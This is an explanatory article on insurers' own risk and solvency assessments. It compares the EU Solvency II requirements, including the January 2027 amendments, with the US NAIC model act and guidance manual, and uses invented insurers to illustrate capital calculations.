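# The own view of risk and the use test in insurers' own risk and solvency assessments

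## What an own risk and solvency assessment is, and why regulators require one

An own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) is the process by which an insurer assesses all its material risks and the capital or other means it needs to meet them. Every insurer under Solvency II, the European Union's system of insurance regulation, must carry one out. Larger insurers in the United States and insurers in many other countries have similar duties. The insurer records the assessment and its result in a report for its board and its supervisor.

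Regulators have a formula for the capital an insurer must hold, but one formula has to cover thousands of firms. In the Solvency II Directive, the European Parliament and Council (2009) say the formula should reflect the risks of "most" insurers, and accept that it may fit some badly. The law therefore also requires each insurer to work out what could go wrong in its own business and what it would need to survive, and to take the answer into account in its strategic decisions.

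### How insurers fail

An insurer sells policies before it knows what they will cost, and with pensions it may not find out for decades. It collects premiums, invests them and pays claims as they fall due, so its balance sheet always contains a very large estimate of the value of what it owes on the policies it has sold. Solvency II sets this estimate, called the technical provisions, at the amount the insurer would have to pay another insurer to take over those obligations today. The insurer's own funds, the capital it has available to absorb losses, are broadly its assets minus the technical provisions and any other debts.

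A hypothetical insurer has assets of €1,200 million, technical provisions of €1,000 million and no other debts, so its own funds are €200 million. If claims cost 10% more than it estimated, the provisions rise to €1,100 million and its own funds halve. If its investments also lose 10% that year, its assets fall to €1,080 million and it owes more than it has. It may still have plenty of cash and could go on paying claims for years before the money ran out.

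An insurer that underestimates its claims therefore looks sound, even profitable, for some time. CBL Insurance of New Zealand went into liquidation in 2018 after setting its provisions for claims far too low. RegAlert's *Independent Review of the Supervision of CBL Insurance Ltd by the RBNZ* (2022), a summary of an official review, reports that the country's central bank suspected problems between 2014 and 2016 but did not act decisively, partly because it relied too heavily on the advice of the insurer's appointed actuary. Customers are less able than the supervisor to notice such problems, and often cannot leave if they do. The Bank of England (2012) pointed out that people with products such as annuities have little freedom to switch insurer, and that holders of some policies wait many years for payment.

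Supervisors' files hold some of the best evidence on why insurers get into trouble. In 2001 the European Commission began a fundamental review of insurance regulation, and a working group of national supervisors studied the solvency problems of 1996 to 2001. Paul Sharma of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, chaired the group, and its findings are still known as the Sharma report. McDonnell (2002), the principal author, describes two exercises in *Prudential Supervision of Insurance Undertakings*. The group first surveyed supervisors on failures and near misses, and they mostly reported technical mistakes such as poor investments or underpriced policies. It then examined twenty-one cases in detail, with up to eight risks in each, and found a longer chain of causes behind the mistakes.

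The trouble usually began with managers who lacked the necessary competence, or with a parent company that had aims other than running a sound insurer. Weak controls followed, and then a bad decision about risk. This left the firm vulnerable to an outside event, such as a storm or a fall in interest rates, which did the visible damage. Management problems underlay all twenty-one cases, but in only two had anyone identified and addressed them before outside events had serious effects. Members of the group could often name another firm that had survived the same event, such as the European storms of December 1999. Nearly always, the firm that got into difficulty had a weakness in its management or operations that the other firm did not.

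In one of the cases, a life insurer's assessment of its own risks proved worthless. The supervisor had surveyed life insurers about their exposure to falling interest rates, which make long-term guarantees to customers expensive to honour. The insurer's managers and internal actuary reviewed its exposure superficially and reported no problems. Shortly afterwards, the firm breached its solvency margin.

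The Sharma group chose its cases to cover the main types of risk, so they are not a random sample of insurers or even of failures. It also combined them into anonymous types, which outsiders cannot check. Its members knew how each case had ended, and with hindsight almost any large loss can look like bad management. McDonnell grants that a well-managed firm can still fail. The cases do support the narrower claim that a supervisor who watches only the capital figure will usually notice trouble late. European supervisors have since gathered a larger set of cases. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA, 2019) drew on a sample of 180 affected insurers in 31 countries between 1999 and 2016.

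### What the capital formula measures

The main capital rule in Solvency II is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). Article 101 of the directive, which EIOPA publishes online as *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets it at the value-at-risk of own funds at 99.5% confidence over one year. This is the smallest amount that has at least a 99.5% probability of covering the fall in own funds over the next twelve months. An insurer that holds exactly this much should face ruin no more than once in 200 years. The calculation covers existing policies and the new business the firm expects to write in the coming year. For existing policies it counts only unexpected losses, since the technical provisions already allow for expected ones.

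Most insurers use the standard formula, the EU's common method. The insurer first works out a capital figure for each category of risk, such as market risk (losses on investments) or underwriting risk (claims worse than expected). It then combines the figures with correlations that the directive lays down. Suppose the invented insurer would lose €100 million on its investments in a one-in-200 year for markets, and €60 million in a one-in-200 year for claims. The two disasters seldom coincide, so the formula does not simply add them. With the prescribed correlation of 0.25 between market risk and non-life underwriting risk, and leaving the other categories aside, the result is

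√(100² + 60² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 60) ≈ €129 million.

The firm's own funds of €200 million are about 155% of that, which looks comfortable.

Now suppose this firm resembles one in the Sharma report that sold financial guarantees and invested in commercial property. A deep economic depression hit both sides of that firm's balance sheet at once. Because the two losses tend to occur together at such a firm, the right figure is closer to their plain sum of €160 million. A correlation of 0.25 may be reasonable across the industry and still be wrong for this insurer, and the people who chose its investments and sold its guarantees are best placed to see that.

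An insurer may depart from the common method by using its own data for certain underwriting parameters. It may also apply to use an internal model, which is its own model for calculating all or part of the SCR. The supervisor must approve the model beforehand, and one condition of approval, the use test, is that the insurer widely uses the model in running its business.

Even a good model of the SCR leaves out some risks. The operational risk in Article 101 includes legal risk but excludes reputation and the risks that arise from strategic decisions. Excluding strategic risk is awkward because the Sharma report describes how strategy repeatedly got insurers into trouble. Stagnating firms moved into lines they did not understand, and a bank set up a general insurer whose managers had little insurance expertise. The directive's preamble acknowledges that governance is the only proper way to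 address some risks. The SCR's one-year horizon is also short for a firm that has guaranteed returns for thirty years.

Practitioners and critics also disagree about how much the 99.5% means. Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, calls the measure a fallacy. He observes that two hundred years ago Europe was just emerging from the Napoleonic Wars, and that storms, legal systems and health care have all changed since, so the past offers no stable record for estimating a one-in-200-year crisis. Heath, Campbell and colleagues (2009), in *What is a 1-in-200?*, a paper by British insurance practitioners, keep the standard but argue that a definition must allow for systematic events, which hit many parts of an insurer, or the whole market, together. The SCR still has a use despite Frezal's objection, since supervisors need some common measure. But the figure rests on judgement whoever produces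 it, so a firm that treats it as a measurement stops thinking about its risks too early.

The Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR) is a second, harder floor below the SCR. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Minimum Capital Requirement* gives a simple formula for it, calibrated to 85% confidence over one year. The result must lie between 25% and 45% of the SCR and above a fixed minimum, which is €4 million for a life insurer. For the invented firm, that means an MCR between €32 million and €58 million. Supervisors intervene more forcefully as own funds fall from the SCR towards the MCR. An insurer that drops below the MCR and cannot recover within a short period loses its authorisation.

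### The ORSA's place in Solvency II

Solvency II has three pillars. The first contains the rules for valuing assets and liabilities and for calculating the SCR and the MCR. The second covers governance, risk management and the supervisor's review of the firm, and the third covers reporting and public disclosure. The ORSA belongs to the second pillar, so the firm's estimate of the capital and other means it needs is not a further legal requirement. EU law calls this estimate the firm's overall solvency needs. If the guarantee insurer concludes that it needs €160 million when its SCR is €129 million, it breaks no rule by holding €140 million. Its supervisor can impose extra capital, called a capital add-on, only in exceptional circumstances and as a last resort.

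A high estimate does not automatically raise a firm's capital requirement, so the firm has less reason to understate its estimate. For the same reason, the firm faces no automatic penalty if it ignores the estimate.

The older models for the ORSA worked differently. According to Mondaq's *The Future Regulation of Insurance*, the FSA had announced while the EU review was still under way that it would take a much closer interest in insurers' boards. From 2005 it required British insurers to produce individual capital assessments, in which each firm estimated the capital it needed against its own risks, normally to the same 99.5% standard. The FSA reviewed the estimate and replied with guidance on how much capital it thought the firm should hold. Banks were acquiring a similar duty under Basel II, the international banking accord of 2004, which requires a bank to run an internal capital adequacy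 assessment process (ICAAP). The bank's supervisor reviews the process and may then demand more capital. In both systems, the firm produced its figure knowing that the supervisor might respond with a higher one.

The EU kept the self-assessment but linked it less closely to the capital requirement. When the European Commission proposed the new regime, it criticised the existing rules as insensitive to risk and promised that responsibility for an insurer's soundness would be "pushed back firmly to its management, where it belongs" (*Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2007)361*, 2007). The Sharma group had laid the groundwork by arguing that supervisors should not take risk decisions for firms, that building a model makes senior managers think systematically about their risks, and that managers remain responsible for the assumptions even when actuaries or outside advisers do the modelling.

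The directive became law in 2009 and has applied since January 2016. According to the European Commission, a set of amendments will apply from 30 January 2027. Other jurisdictions acted before the directive applied. In 2011 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets standards for supervisors worldwide, put the ORSA into Insurance Core Principle 16 (ICP 16), its standard on risk management for solvency purposes. The standard does not bind insurers directly, but supervisors from many countries have written it into their own rules. In the United States, where the states regulate insurance, the state commissioners' association adopted a model act in September 2012 for state legislatures to enact.

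### A view of risk and the use of it

These laws make two demands, and a firm can meet one without meeting the other. The firm should have its own view of risk, reached by methods it chose and can defend, and that view should affect decisions such as which policies it sells, how much reinsurance it buys and whether it pays a dividend. A risk department can produce an excellent analysis that the directors don't consider when they decide whether to approve an acquisition. A board can also closely follow a risk figure that came straight from the standard formula or a consultant, without anyone at the firm having asked whether it suits the business. A supervisor has to examine the firm's decisions to find the first fault and its assumptions to find the second.

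Gabriel Bernardino, who had represented Portugal in the Sharma group, was chairman of EIOPA when it drafted its ORSA guidelines. Insurance Journal (2012) quotes him describing the ORSA as "a top down process owned by the undertaking's Board". Such ownership is hard to require by law. A supervisor can demand a document, a board meeting and a signature, and can punish a firm that fails to supply them, but a firm can supply all three without believing the assessment. The more precisely the supervisor specifies a good assessment, the easier it is for a firm to copy the specification.

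Insurers wanted both less prescription and more guidance. Respondents in EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 11/008* (2012) insisted that the ORSA was a tool for management and complained that some of the draft guidelines were too prescriptive. The consultation also drew requests for further guidance, examples and a sample report. Some respondents wanted approved templates and risk categories for captives, the insurers that industrial groups set up to cover their own risks. EIOPA declined to design a special approach for captives and told firms that it expected them to have the expertise to find their own solutions. An insurer that fills in an approved list of risks has hardly formed its own view, and it is unclear whether a law can make a firm own a judgement rather than merely produce one.

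## What EU and US law require

EU law requires insurers to use their own judgement of risk in decisions and to describe it to a regulator, while US law relies mainly on the description. Article 45 of the Solvency II Directive is about a page long and leaves most of the method to the insurer. The US model act is longer overall, but its section on confidentiality is far longer than its section on the assessment. A separate manual sets out what insurers should report.

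### Article 45 as it stands

Insurers must carry out the ORSA as part of their risk management. According to EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*, it must cover at least three matters.

The assessment must cover, among other things, the insurer's overall solvency needs, given its own risk profile, approved risk tolerance limits and business strategy. Two firms with identical policies and investments can therefore reach different answers. A firm needs more capital if it plans to double its sales of guarantees next year than if it plans to stop selling them, and more if its board wants it to survive a one-in-500-year loss rather than a one-in-200-year loss.

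The insurer must also assess whether it complies continuously with the SCR, the MCR and the rules on technical provisions. The invented insurer from the previous section has own funds of €200 million and an SCR of €129 million, so a loss of more than €71 million would put it in breach if the SCR stayed the same. Its managers need to know what could cause such a loss between annual calculations and how they would respond.

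Some insurers with long-term business get relief in valuing what they owe. One form, the volatility adjustment, raises the interest rate at which they discount future payments, which lowers their technical provisions. These insurers must assess their compliance both with and without the relief. If the adjustment had lowered the invented insurer's provisions by €30 million, its own funds without it would be €170 million, or about 132% of the SCR instead of 155%, ignoring tax and any change in the SCR itself.

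The remaining assessment concerns how far the firm's risk profile deviates from the assumptions underlying the SCR. It is easily confused with the estimate of overall solvency needs, because both can produce a gap between the firm's figure and the formula's. Suppose the insurer that sells financial guarantees and invests in property decides it needs €180 million, which is €51 million more than its SCR. It attributes €31 million of the gap to its belief that its two main losses would occur together, which is a deviation from the formula's assumptions. The other €20 million is a cushion the directors want to keep a credit rating, and is unrelated to whether the formula fits. A supervisor who saw only the total could not tell whether the formula fitted the firm badly or the directors were being cautious.

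A firm with an internal model must make the same comparison against its model, including the recalibration that converts the model's risk figures into the SCR's 99.5% one-year measure.

Insurers choose their own methods for estimating their overall solvency needs but must be able to demonstrate them. Their processes must be proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of their risks. The processes must also cover the short and long term and the risks to which the firm "is or could be exposed", so the assessment goes beyond the SCR's one-year horizon and its list of risk categories.

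Article 45(4) requires insurers to make the ORSA an integral part of their business strategy and to take it into account "on an ongoing basis" in their strategic decisions. This use requirement binds every insurer under the directive, with or without an internal model. The wording is loose, because Article 45 does not define a strategic decision and directors can take an assessment into account and then decide against it. A stricter rule would give directors a reason to keep their estimate low, but the loose wording makes it hard for a supervisor to prove that a board ignored its ORSA.

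An insurer must carry out the assessment regularly, repeat it without delay after any significant change in its risk profile, and report the results of each ORSA to its supervisor. For example, an insurer that transforms its business by buying a rival in March cannot wait for the assessment it had planned for December.

Under paragraph 7, the ORSA sets no capital requirement, but this gives a candid firm only limited protection. Article 37 allows a capital add-on if, among other grounds, the firm's risk profile deviates significantly from the SCR's assumptions. The firm has to analyse that deviation and send its supervisor the result. An insurer that writes frankly about how badly the assumptions fit it therefore gives the supervisor evidence it could use to raise the insurer's capital requirement.

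Article 45 places all these duties on the insurer and does not mention the board, but other parts of the directive make the board ultimately responsible for compliance. In its guidelines, which it proposed cutting back in 2026, EIOPA expects directors to take an active part.

### What changes in January 2027

Directive (EU) 2025/2 is the first thorough revision of Solvency II since Solvency II began to apply. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2025/2* (2025), the directive entered into force on 28 January 2025. Member states have until 29 January 2027 to write it into national law, and the new rules apply from the following day.

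The amended Article 45, which appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)581*, adds two subjects to every insurer's ORSA. The insurer must analyse the macroeconomic situation and possible developments in the economy and financial markets. At a minimum this includes:

- interest rates and spreads
- financial market indices
- inflation
- the insurer's connections with other financial firms
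- climate change, pandemics and other catastrophes

It must also assess whether it could pay policyholders and other creditors when payments fall due, even under stress. A solvent firm can fail this test. The invented insurer's assets of €1,200 million exceed its provisions of €1,000 million, but if most of those assets were office buildings, it could run out of cash in a month when many customers surrendered their policies.

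An insurer must also analyse macroprudential risk, meaning risk to the financial system as a whole, but only if its supervisor makes a reasoned request. It must then consider how system-wide problems, such as a credit downturn or herding among investors, could affect its business, and how its own activities could affect markets and become a source of systemic risk. Before this amendment, the matters listed in Article 45 concerned only dangers to the insurer itself.

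Supervisors must share their macroprudential concerns with the firm, along with any input parameters relevant to the assessment. This is sensible because a single insurer cannot see what its competitors hold, but part of the firm's own assessment will then start from the supervisor's assumptions. Where a separate authority is responsible for financial stability, the supervisor must send that authority its macroprudential findings from insurers' ORSAs. Each year, the supervisor must also tell EIOPA and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU financial system, which insurers it has asked for the extra analysis.

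The requirement to carry out the ORSA "regularly" becomes a requirement to do so annually, and still without delay after a significant change in risk. Small and non-complex insurers, a new legal category, may do it every two years unless the supervisor decides otherwise. To qualify, a firm must meet a long list of conditions for two consecutive years:

- A non-life insurer may write no more than €100 million of premiums a year, and its claims and expenses over three years must average less than its premiums.
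- A life insurer may have technical provisions of up to €1,000 million, with limited exposure to interest rates.
- Both must cover their SCR, and neither may use an internal model.

The firm notifies its supervisor and receives the classification automatically unless the supervisor objects within two months. The directive also lets other insurers ask their supervisor to approve certain measures, including the two-year cycle.

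Captives get the two-year option on easier terms. A captive qualifies if it insures only companies in its own group, with a small allowance for individuals under the group's policies, and writes no compulsory third-party liability insurance. In 2012 EIOPA refused to design a special approach for captives. The legislature has now granted them one for how often they must do the assessment, but they must still monitor their risks continuously between assessments.

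The new Article 45a requires every insurer to assess whether it has a material exposure to climate change risk and to justify the answer in its ORSA. An insurer with a material exposure must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one in which global warming stays below two degrees Celsius and one in which it significantly exceeds two degrees. At least every three years, the insurer must analyse their effect on its business and review the scenarios themselves. Small and non-complex insurers must assess materiality but are exempt from the scenario requirements.

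The law therefore sets the temperatures, but the insurer still has to work out how they would affect flood claims in the places it covers or the value of the bonds it holds. Some of the result will become public in the annual report that insurers already publish on their solvency and financial condition. In the part written for market professionals, insurers will have to indicate whether they have a material climate exposure and, where relevant, whether they have taken any action. Small and non-complex insurers may leave this out and publish only figures.

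The revision also allows more of the smallest insurers to leave Solvency II, and therefore its ORSA requirement. An insurer can fall outside the directive if it has annual premiums of no more than €15 million and technical provisions of no more than €50 million, and meets certain other conditions.

Two EU measures of February 2026 changed related rules but did not amend Article 45. Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026) describes the first, a set of detailed rules on matters such as technical provisions, own funds and narrative reporting. These rules rank below the Solvency II directive and cannot amend it. The second, known as the Omnibus, is a directive that amends the law on audit, accounting, sustainability reporting and corporate due diligence. BDO's *Final Omnibus changes published in the EU Official Journal* (2026) does not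 list Solvency II among the laws the Omnibus changes.

EU member states are still putting the revised Solvency II directive into national law. Luxembourg began with a bill of 17 July 2026, according to Lexgo's *Solvency II review implementation in Luxembourg* (2026). According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, a Dutch proposal would let small and non-complex insurers perform the ORSA less often, as the directive provides.

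None of these changes applies in the UK, which kept the older duties when it left the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, sets out those duties in its rulebook. A British insurer must still make the three assessments, take the ORSA into account in its strategic decisions, reassess after a significant change in risk and report the results. The UK's own reform of Solvency II, finished at the end of 2024, left these duties in place. The PRA handles climate risk through a separate statement of what it expects from firms.

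### The US model act

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state commissioners, drafted the US model act, the *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012). The act requires an insurer to maintain a risk management framework and to conduct an ORSA at least once a year and whenever its risk profile changes significantly. It makes the assessment confidential and ties it to the insurer's current business plan. Insurers filed their first reports under the act in 2015.

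The act applies only to larger firms. An insurer is exempt if it writes less than $500 million of premiums a year and any group it belongs to writes less than $1 billion. Premiums count wherever in the world the firm earns them, but business that it reinsures with the federal crop and flood programmes does not. The two thresholds interact:

- An insurer with $300 million of premiums in a group with $700 million is exempt.
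- If the same insurer belongs to a group with $2 billion, the group's filing must cover every insurer in it, including this one.
- An insurer with $600 million in a group with $800 million has to report only on itself.

An independent American insurer with $100 million of premiums is therefore exempt from the ORSA, while a similar firm in the EU must carry one out. An American firm that outgrows the exemption gets time to prepare. If it crosses the threshold at the end of 2026, it would report on 2027 and could file as late as December 2028, unless its state sets an earlier date.

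A state commissioner can remove the exemption in unusual circumstances, particularly if the insurer's capital falls below a certain level or it shows other signs of trouble. This closes a gap, but late, since a small insurer may have to produce its first ORSA when it is already struggling.

An insurer submits an ORSA Summary Report, a high-level account of the assessment, to its regulator no more than once a year. A group sends the report to its lead state, which coordinates supervision of the group. The chief risk officer, or another executive responsible for risk management, must sign the report and attest, to the best of their knowledge and belief, that the insurer applies the risk management process it describes and that the board or one of its committees has received a copy. A sample attestation that regulators proposed in 2026 is two sentences long (NAIC, *Financial Condition (E) Committee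 August 14, 2026, Minutes*, 2026).

The act does not require the directors to discuss the report, approve it or consider it when they make decisions. But the officer's signature does create a weak kind of use requirement. If the report describes how the capital assessment feeds into business planning, the officer is vouching that it does, though a vague report commits the officer to very little.

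The act exempts the Summary Report and related documents from public records laws. Private litigants cannot subpoena them, use them as evidence or make the commissioner testify about them. The commissioner may use them in regulatory or legal action and may share them with other regulators, the NAIC and consultants who agree in writing to keep them confidential. The NAIC may not keep them in a permanent database after it finishes its analysis. The act's stated reason for confidentiality is that the reports contain trade secrets. Confidentiality presumably also makes insurers more willing to put bad news in writing, but it leaves policyholders and researchers unable to judge the quality of the reports.

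The act's only penalty is a fine for each day an insurer files late without just cause, up to a maximum. The model act leaves each state to set both amounts, and the commissioner may reduce the fine if it would cause financial hardship. The only penalties section in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Chapter 176V*, that state's version of the act, also covers failure to file on time. A shallow ORSA filed on time therefore draws no fine, and the commissioner would have to deal with it through questions, examinations or powers under other laws.

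### The Guidance Manual and the Summary Report

The model act requires insurers to prepare the Summary Report in line with the NAIC's Guidance Manual. Changes to the manual take effect on 1 January of the year after the NAIC adopts them, so regulators can revise what insurers report without asking every state legislature to amend its law.

The December 2025 edition of NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guidance Manual* (2025) has been in force throughout 2026. Its cover letter lists four main changes: the lead state may check an international group's worldwide premiums; the report must include captives; new filers have a clear timetable; and groups should consider whether they can service their debt as well as how much they owe. On 13 August 2025, the NAIC's financial committee approved the working group report that contained the revisions (NAIC, *Financial Condition (E) Committee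 August 13, 2025, Minutes*, 2025), and NAIC (2025) later referred to the manual as adopted in August. The NAIC has also published a misleading copy that is dated December 2025 but contains wording regulators did not propose until June 2026.

The NAIC manual divides the Summary Report into three sections. Section 1 describes the insurer's risk management framework. In it, the insurer should explain who is responsible for risk, how it identifies and ranks risks, what its risk appetite and limits are, and how it controls and reports on risks. The insurer should also set out the main goals of its business strategy and show how its risk tolerances relate to the amount and quality of its capital.

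Section 2 covers the insurer's exposure to each material risk in normal and stressed conditions. The insurer may quantify the exposure or, for risks such as reputational damage, assess it qualitatively. The NAIC does not believe that one standard set of stresses would suit every insurer, though a commissioner may comment on how severe the stresses should be.

Insurers have found this section difficult. In a comment letter included in NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026), Missouri's insurance department suggested two ways to complete it. An insurer that runs thousands of simulations can treat the average result as normal and read the one-in-100-year or one-in-250-year loss from the same results. An insurer without such a model can list perhaps ten possible events in the next twelve months, say which is most likely, and estimate how much capital each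 would cost.

Missouri also observed that many companies use risk-based capital (RBC), the American regulators' formula, to measure capital in their ORSA. An insurer that relied on RBC alone would be reporting the regulators' view of risk instead of its own. RBC also gives no information about the range of events that might affect a firm, so these companies have to add their own stress tests.

In Section 3, the insurer compares the capital it has with the capital it needs for all its risks across the whole group, and explains how it calculated both figures. It chooses the measure of risk, the time horizon, the level of safety and the way it combines different risks. It then projects its position over its multi-year business plan, in normal and stressed conditions. If it expects to fall short, it should describe the management actions it has taken or would take, such as changing the plan or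 raising capital. The NAIC describes the resulting figure as the capital the group needs to achieve its business objectives. This makes it close to the EU's overall solvency needs and different from a regulatory minimum.

The manual also comes closer than the act to requiring insurers to use the assessment. Under the manual, the assessment of capital should be part of the insurer's management and decision-making culture, and the capital forecast should be closely tied to business planning. For internationally active groups, broadly those that operate in at least three countries and have $50 billion of assets or $10 billion of premiums, the board should approve the risk management strategy. These expectations are guidance, worded with "should" where the EU directive uses "shall". The manual offers an incentive, since a firm whose framework suits its risks may face a lighter examination.

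The working group adopted a new edition of the manual on 23 July 2026, and its parent committee endorsed it on 14 August. The new edition is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It grew out of a survey that drew 25 responses with conflicting concerns. One respondent complained that regulators were asking for detailed breakdowns that the company did not use to manage risk, and that the trend was away from the "Own" in ORSA. Another, who reviews filings for a state, reported that some insurers had removed important information because the manual calls for a "summary".

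The sharpest disagreement concerned a proposal that insurers show how much each material risk contributes to their total capital needs. The American Council of Life Insurers objected that its members plan for total capital and that splitting it by risk would be artificial. The arithmetic of the invented insurer lends this some support. Its market and claims risks need €100 million and €60 million separately but only €129 million together. If the firm divides the €129 million in proportion to the separate figures, market risk accounts for €81 million. If it divides it according to how much each risk adds at the margin, market risk accounts for

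(100² + 0.25 × 100 × 60) / 129 ≈ €89 million.

Neither answer is wrong, and both show that market risk uses much more of the capital, which is roughly what the regulators wanted to learn. Mike Yanacheak of Iowa, who co-chairs the group responsible for the manual, argued that a capital assessment is far more meaningful to a regulator who can see which risks use the capital. He added that insurers could still use their own measure. The regulators amended the draft in response to comments and adopted it unanimously, although the life insurers still had concerns about this part.

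### The two regimes side by side

| | EU: Solvency II | US: NAIC Model Act and manual |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Every insurer under the directive. The smallest fall outside it; from 2027 the limits are €15 million of premiums and €50 million of technical provisions, with other conditions | Insurers with at least $500 million of premiums and groups with at least $1 billion. Commissioners can add others |
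| Board's duty | Ultimately responsible for compliance; EIOPA expects an active part | The board or a committee receives a copy of the report |
| Use in decisions | The insurer must take the ORSA into account in strategic decisions | No duty in the act; the manual expects links to management and planning |
| Frequency | Regularly, and after a significant change in risk. From 2027 annually, with a two-year option for small and non-complex insurers and some captives | At least annually, and after a significant change in risk |
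| Who reads the report | The supervisor. From 2027 financial stability authorities receive its relevant findings | The state commissioner, and other regulators, the NAIC and consultants bound to confidentiality |
| Sanction | None in Article 45; the supervisor uses its general powers, including a capital add-on in exceptional cases | A daily fine for filing late without just cause |

EU and US law differ most on whether insurers must use the ORSA in their decisions. If an EU supervisor finds that an insurer approved a major acquisition without considering its ORSA, the supervisor can cite a breach of Article 45. A US commissioner who finds the same may doubt the quality of the insurer's risk management, but the model act has no equivalent rule to cite. The two regimes are more alike on enforcement than they appear, because neither attaches a specific penalty to a poor assessment.

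A European group can sometimes give an American commissioner the same ORSA report that it gave its home supervisor. The model act allows an insurer to file a report that it or another member of its group has already given to a foreign supervisor, if the information is comparable and any report in another language comes with an English translation. European law also requires the group to use the assessment behind the report.

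## Estimating the firm's own solvency needs

An insurer estimates its overall solvency needs by listing its material risks, deciding which of them to cover with capital, and working out how much capital those risks require now and over the period of its business plan. The guidelines in EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) allow anything from simple stress tests to an elaborate economic capital model, which need not meet the standards for an internal model. EIOPA also told respondents that, for smaller insurers with simple risks, it did not want the estimate to be more complex than the SCR calculation.

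Guidelines 7 to 12 cover the estimate, the checks on compliance with the capital rules and technical provisions, and the test of whether the SCR's assumptions fit the firm. EIOPA (2026) opened a consultation in April on shortening 13 sets of Solvency II guidelines, including those on the ORSA. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, puts the proposed deletions at about 83 of 294 guidelines and expects the revised sets to take effect on 30 January 2027. Hadjistyllis, who summarised European actuaries' response, warns that firms' practice may be consistent only because the guidelines exist. Article 45 will still require the assessments whatever EIOPA deletes.

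This example of the procedure uses a new, invented insurer with own funds of €300 million and a standard-formula SCR of €200 million. It insures many homes along one river and has invested part of its money in office buildings in the same region. Its figures below are in millions of euros.

### Listing the risks

An insurer should list its risks before it models anything. The Dutch Association of Insurers' *Vision on Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (2012), a good-practice guide by risk and capital specialists, recommends describing each risk as an uncertain event, with its causes and the business objectives it could damage. "Flood risk" is too vague. The invented insurer would need to write, for example, that heavy rain on saturated ground makes the river burst its banks, 8,000 customers claim at once, and the firm exhausts its reinsurance. It then estimates how likely and how costly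 the event is, both with its existing controls and without them. The difference between the two estimates shows how heavily the firm depends on controls that might fail.

The same event can affect two insurers quite differently, even when the same term, such as "equity risk", describes both. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *European Actuarial Note on ESAP 3 and ORSA*, an educational document for actuaries, therefore separates a risk, such as a fall in share prices, from a firm's exposure to it. If share prices fall by 40%, an insurer whose customers bear the investment risk loses fees in line with the fall. An insurer that has guaranteed its customers' savings may have to make up the shortfall itself, unless it holds options that pay out when prices fall.

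The list must include material risks that nobody can quantify, such as damage to the firm's reputation or a mistaken strategy. The Actuarial Association of Europe gives the example of the British government's decision to stop requiring people to buy an annuity when they retired. An insurer could hardly have put a probability on that beforehand, but it could have roughly estimated the effect on its sales. The association also warns against spurious accuracy. EIOPA accepts a range of values or a judgement instead of a precise figure, as long as the firm can show its reasoning. This is sensible, although directors can easily overlook a risk that has only a description once they start discussing a single ratio.

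Risk specialists won't know everything that belongs on the list. EIOPA expects contributions from across the firm, and the Actuarial Association of Europe points out that sales staff may understand customers' behaviour in ways that the model's builders do not. The assessment should also consider obligations that are not on the balance sheet, dealings with other companies in the group and weaknesses in the firm's own governance. Firms may be reluctant to write down these weaknesses, but management problems underlay all twenty-one cases in the Sharma report.

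### Capital or other means

For each material risk, the insurer decides whether to hold capital, manage the risk in another way, or do both. It then has to explain the choice.

Capital can absorb losses from almost any cause, including ones the firm did not foresee, and the firm can use it without anyone else's help. But it is expensive and does not make losses less likely. The Dutch Association of Insurers describes extra capital as a buffer until the firm brings the risk back to an acceptable level, for example by transferring it, improving controls or giving up the activity.

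Capital is also a poor remedy for some risks. An insurer that runs short of cash after a flood needs bonds it can sell within days, or a bank's commitment to lend, more than it needs extra own funds.

Reinsurance reduces the insurer's flood losses, but the insurer then depends on the reinsurer's willingness and ability to pay. EIOPA therefore expects the insurer to assess how effective its reinsurance is, and to include the full risk in its solvency needs where the contract does not really transfer it.

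The hypothetical insurer decides to hold capital for flood claims that exceed its reinsurance cover, for investment losses, and for operational failures and cyberattacks. It keeps liquid bonds in case it runs short of cash. It relies on one broker for many of its sales, and it plans to address that risk by signing up other brokers rather than by holding capital. The assessment therefore has to include this plan alongside the capital figure.

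### Choosing the basis for the calculation

Before an insurer can produce a capital figure, it has to decide how to value its assets and liabilities, how far ahead to look, how safe it wants to be and how to combine its risks. The NAIC adds two more choices: whether to count new business, and whether to define solvency by the balance sheet or by cash flow. Any of these choices can change the result even if the firm's risks stay the same.

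Solvency II's valuation rules are the natural starting point because they make the result easier to compare with the SCR. An insurer may use another basis if it gives a better picture of its risks. For example, Solvency II discounts payments too distant for reliable market prices at an interest rate that moves towards a prescribed long-term level, the ultimate forward rate. A life insurer that doubts it will earn that rate can remove it and see how much its liabilities increase. Guideline 9 requires an insurer that uses another basis to explain why that basis suits it better and to estimate the effect in money. When respondents objected, EIOPA replied that wanting to avoid the effort of a Solvency II valuation was not a good enough reason to use another basis. Insurers must still use Solvency II values to check their compliance with the SCR and the MCR.

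A one-year horizon may be long enough for an insurer that can reprice its policies every year. A life insurer may need a longer one, because a slow fall in interest rates can ruin it without causing a disastrous loss in any single year. However, assumptions become less credible the further they extend into the future. One compromise is to measure the risk of loss over one year and repeat the measurement at the end of each year of the business plan. Firms can also use several measures at once. According to the Actuarial Association of Europe, the insurer Kiln Group described seven related views of risk capital in 2013, along with a method for extending its one-year calculation to three years.

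**Confidence level and risk measure.** An insurer that wants a high credit rating may need to hold enough capital for a loss rarer than the SCR's one-in-200. It may also doubt whether value-at-risk is the right measure, because value-at-risk marks a threshold and ignores the size of losses beyond it. Two insurers may both have a one-in-200 loss of 100, even though one could never lose more than 110 and the other could lose 500. Tail value-at-risk, the average of the losses beyond the threshold, would distinguish them. But it depends on the most extreme losses, for which the firm has the least data.

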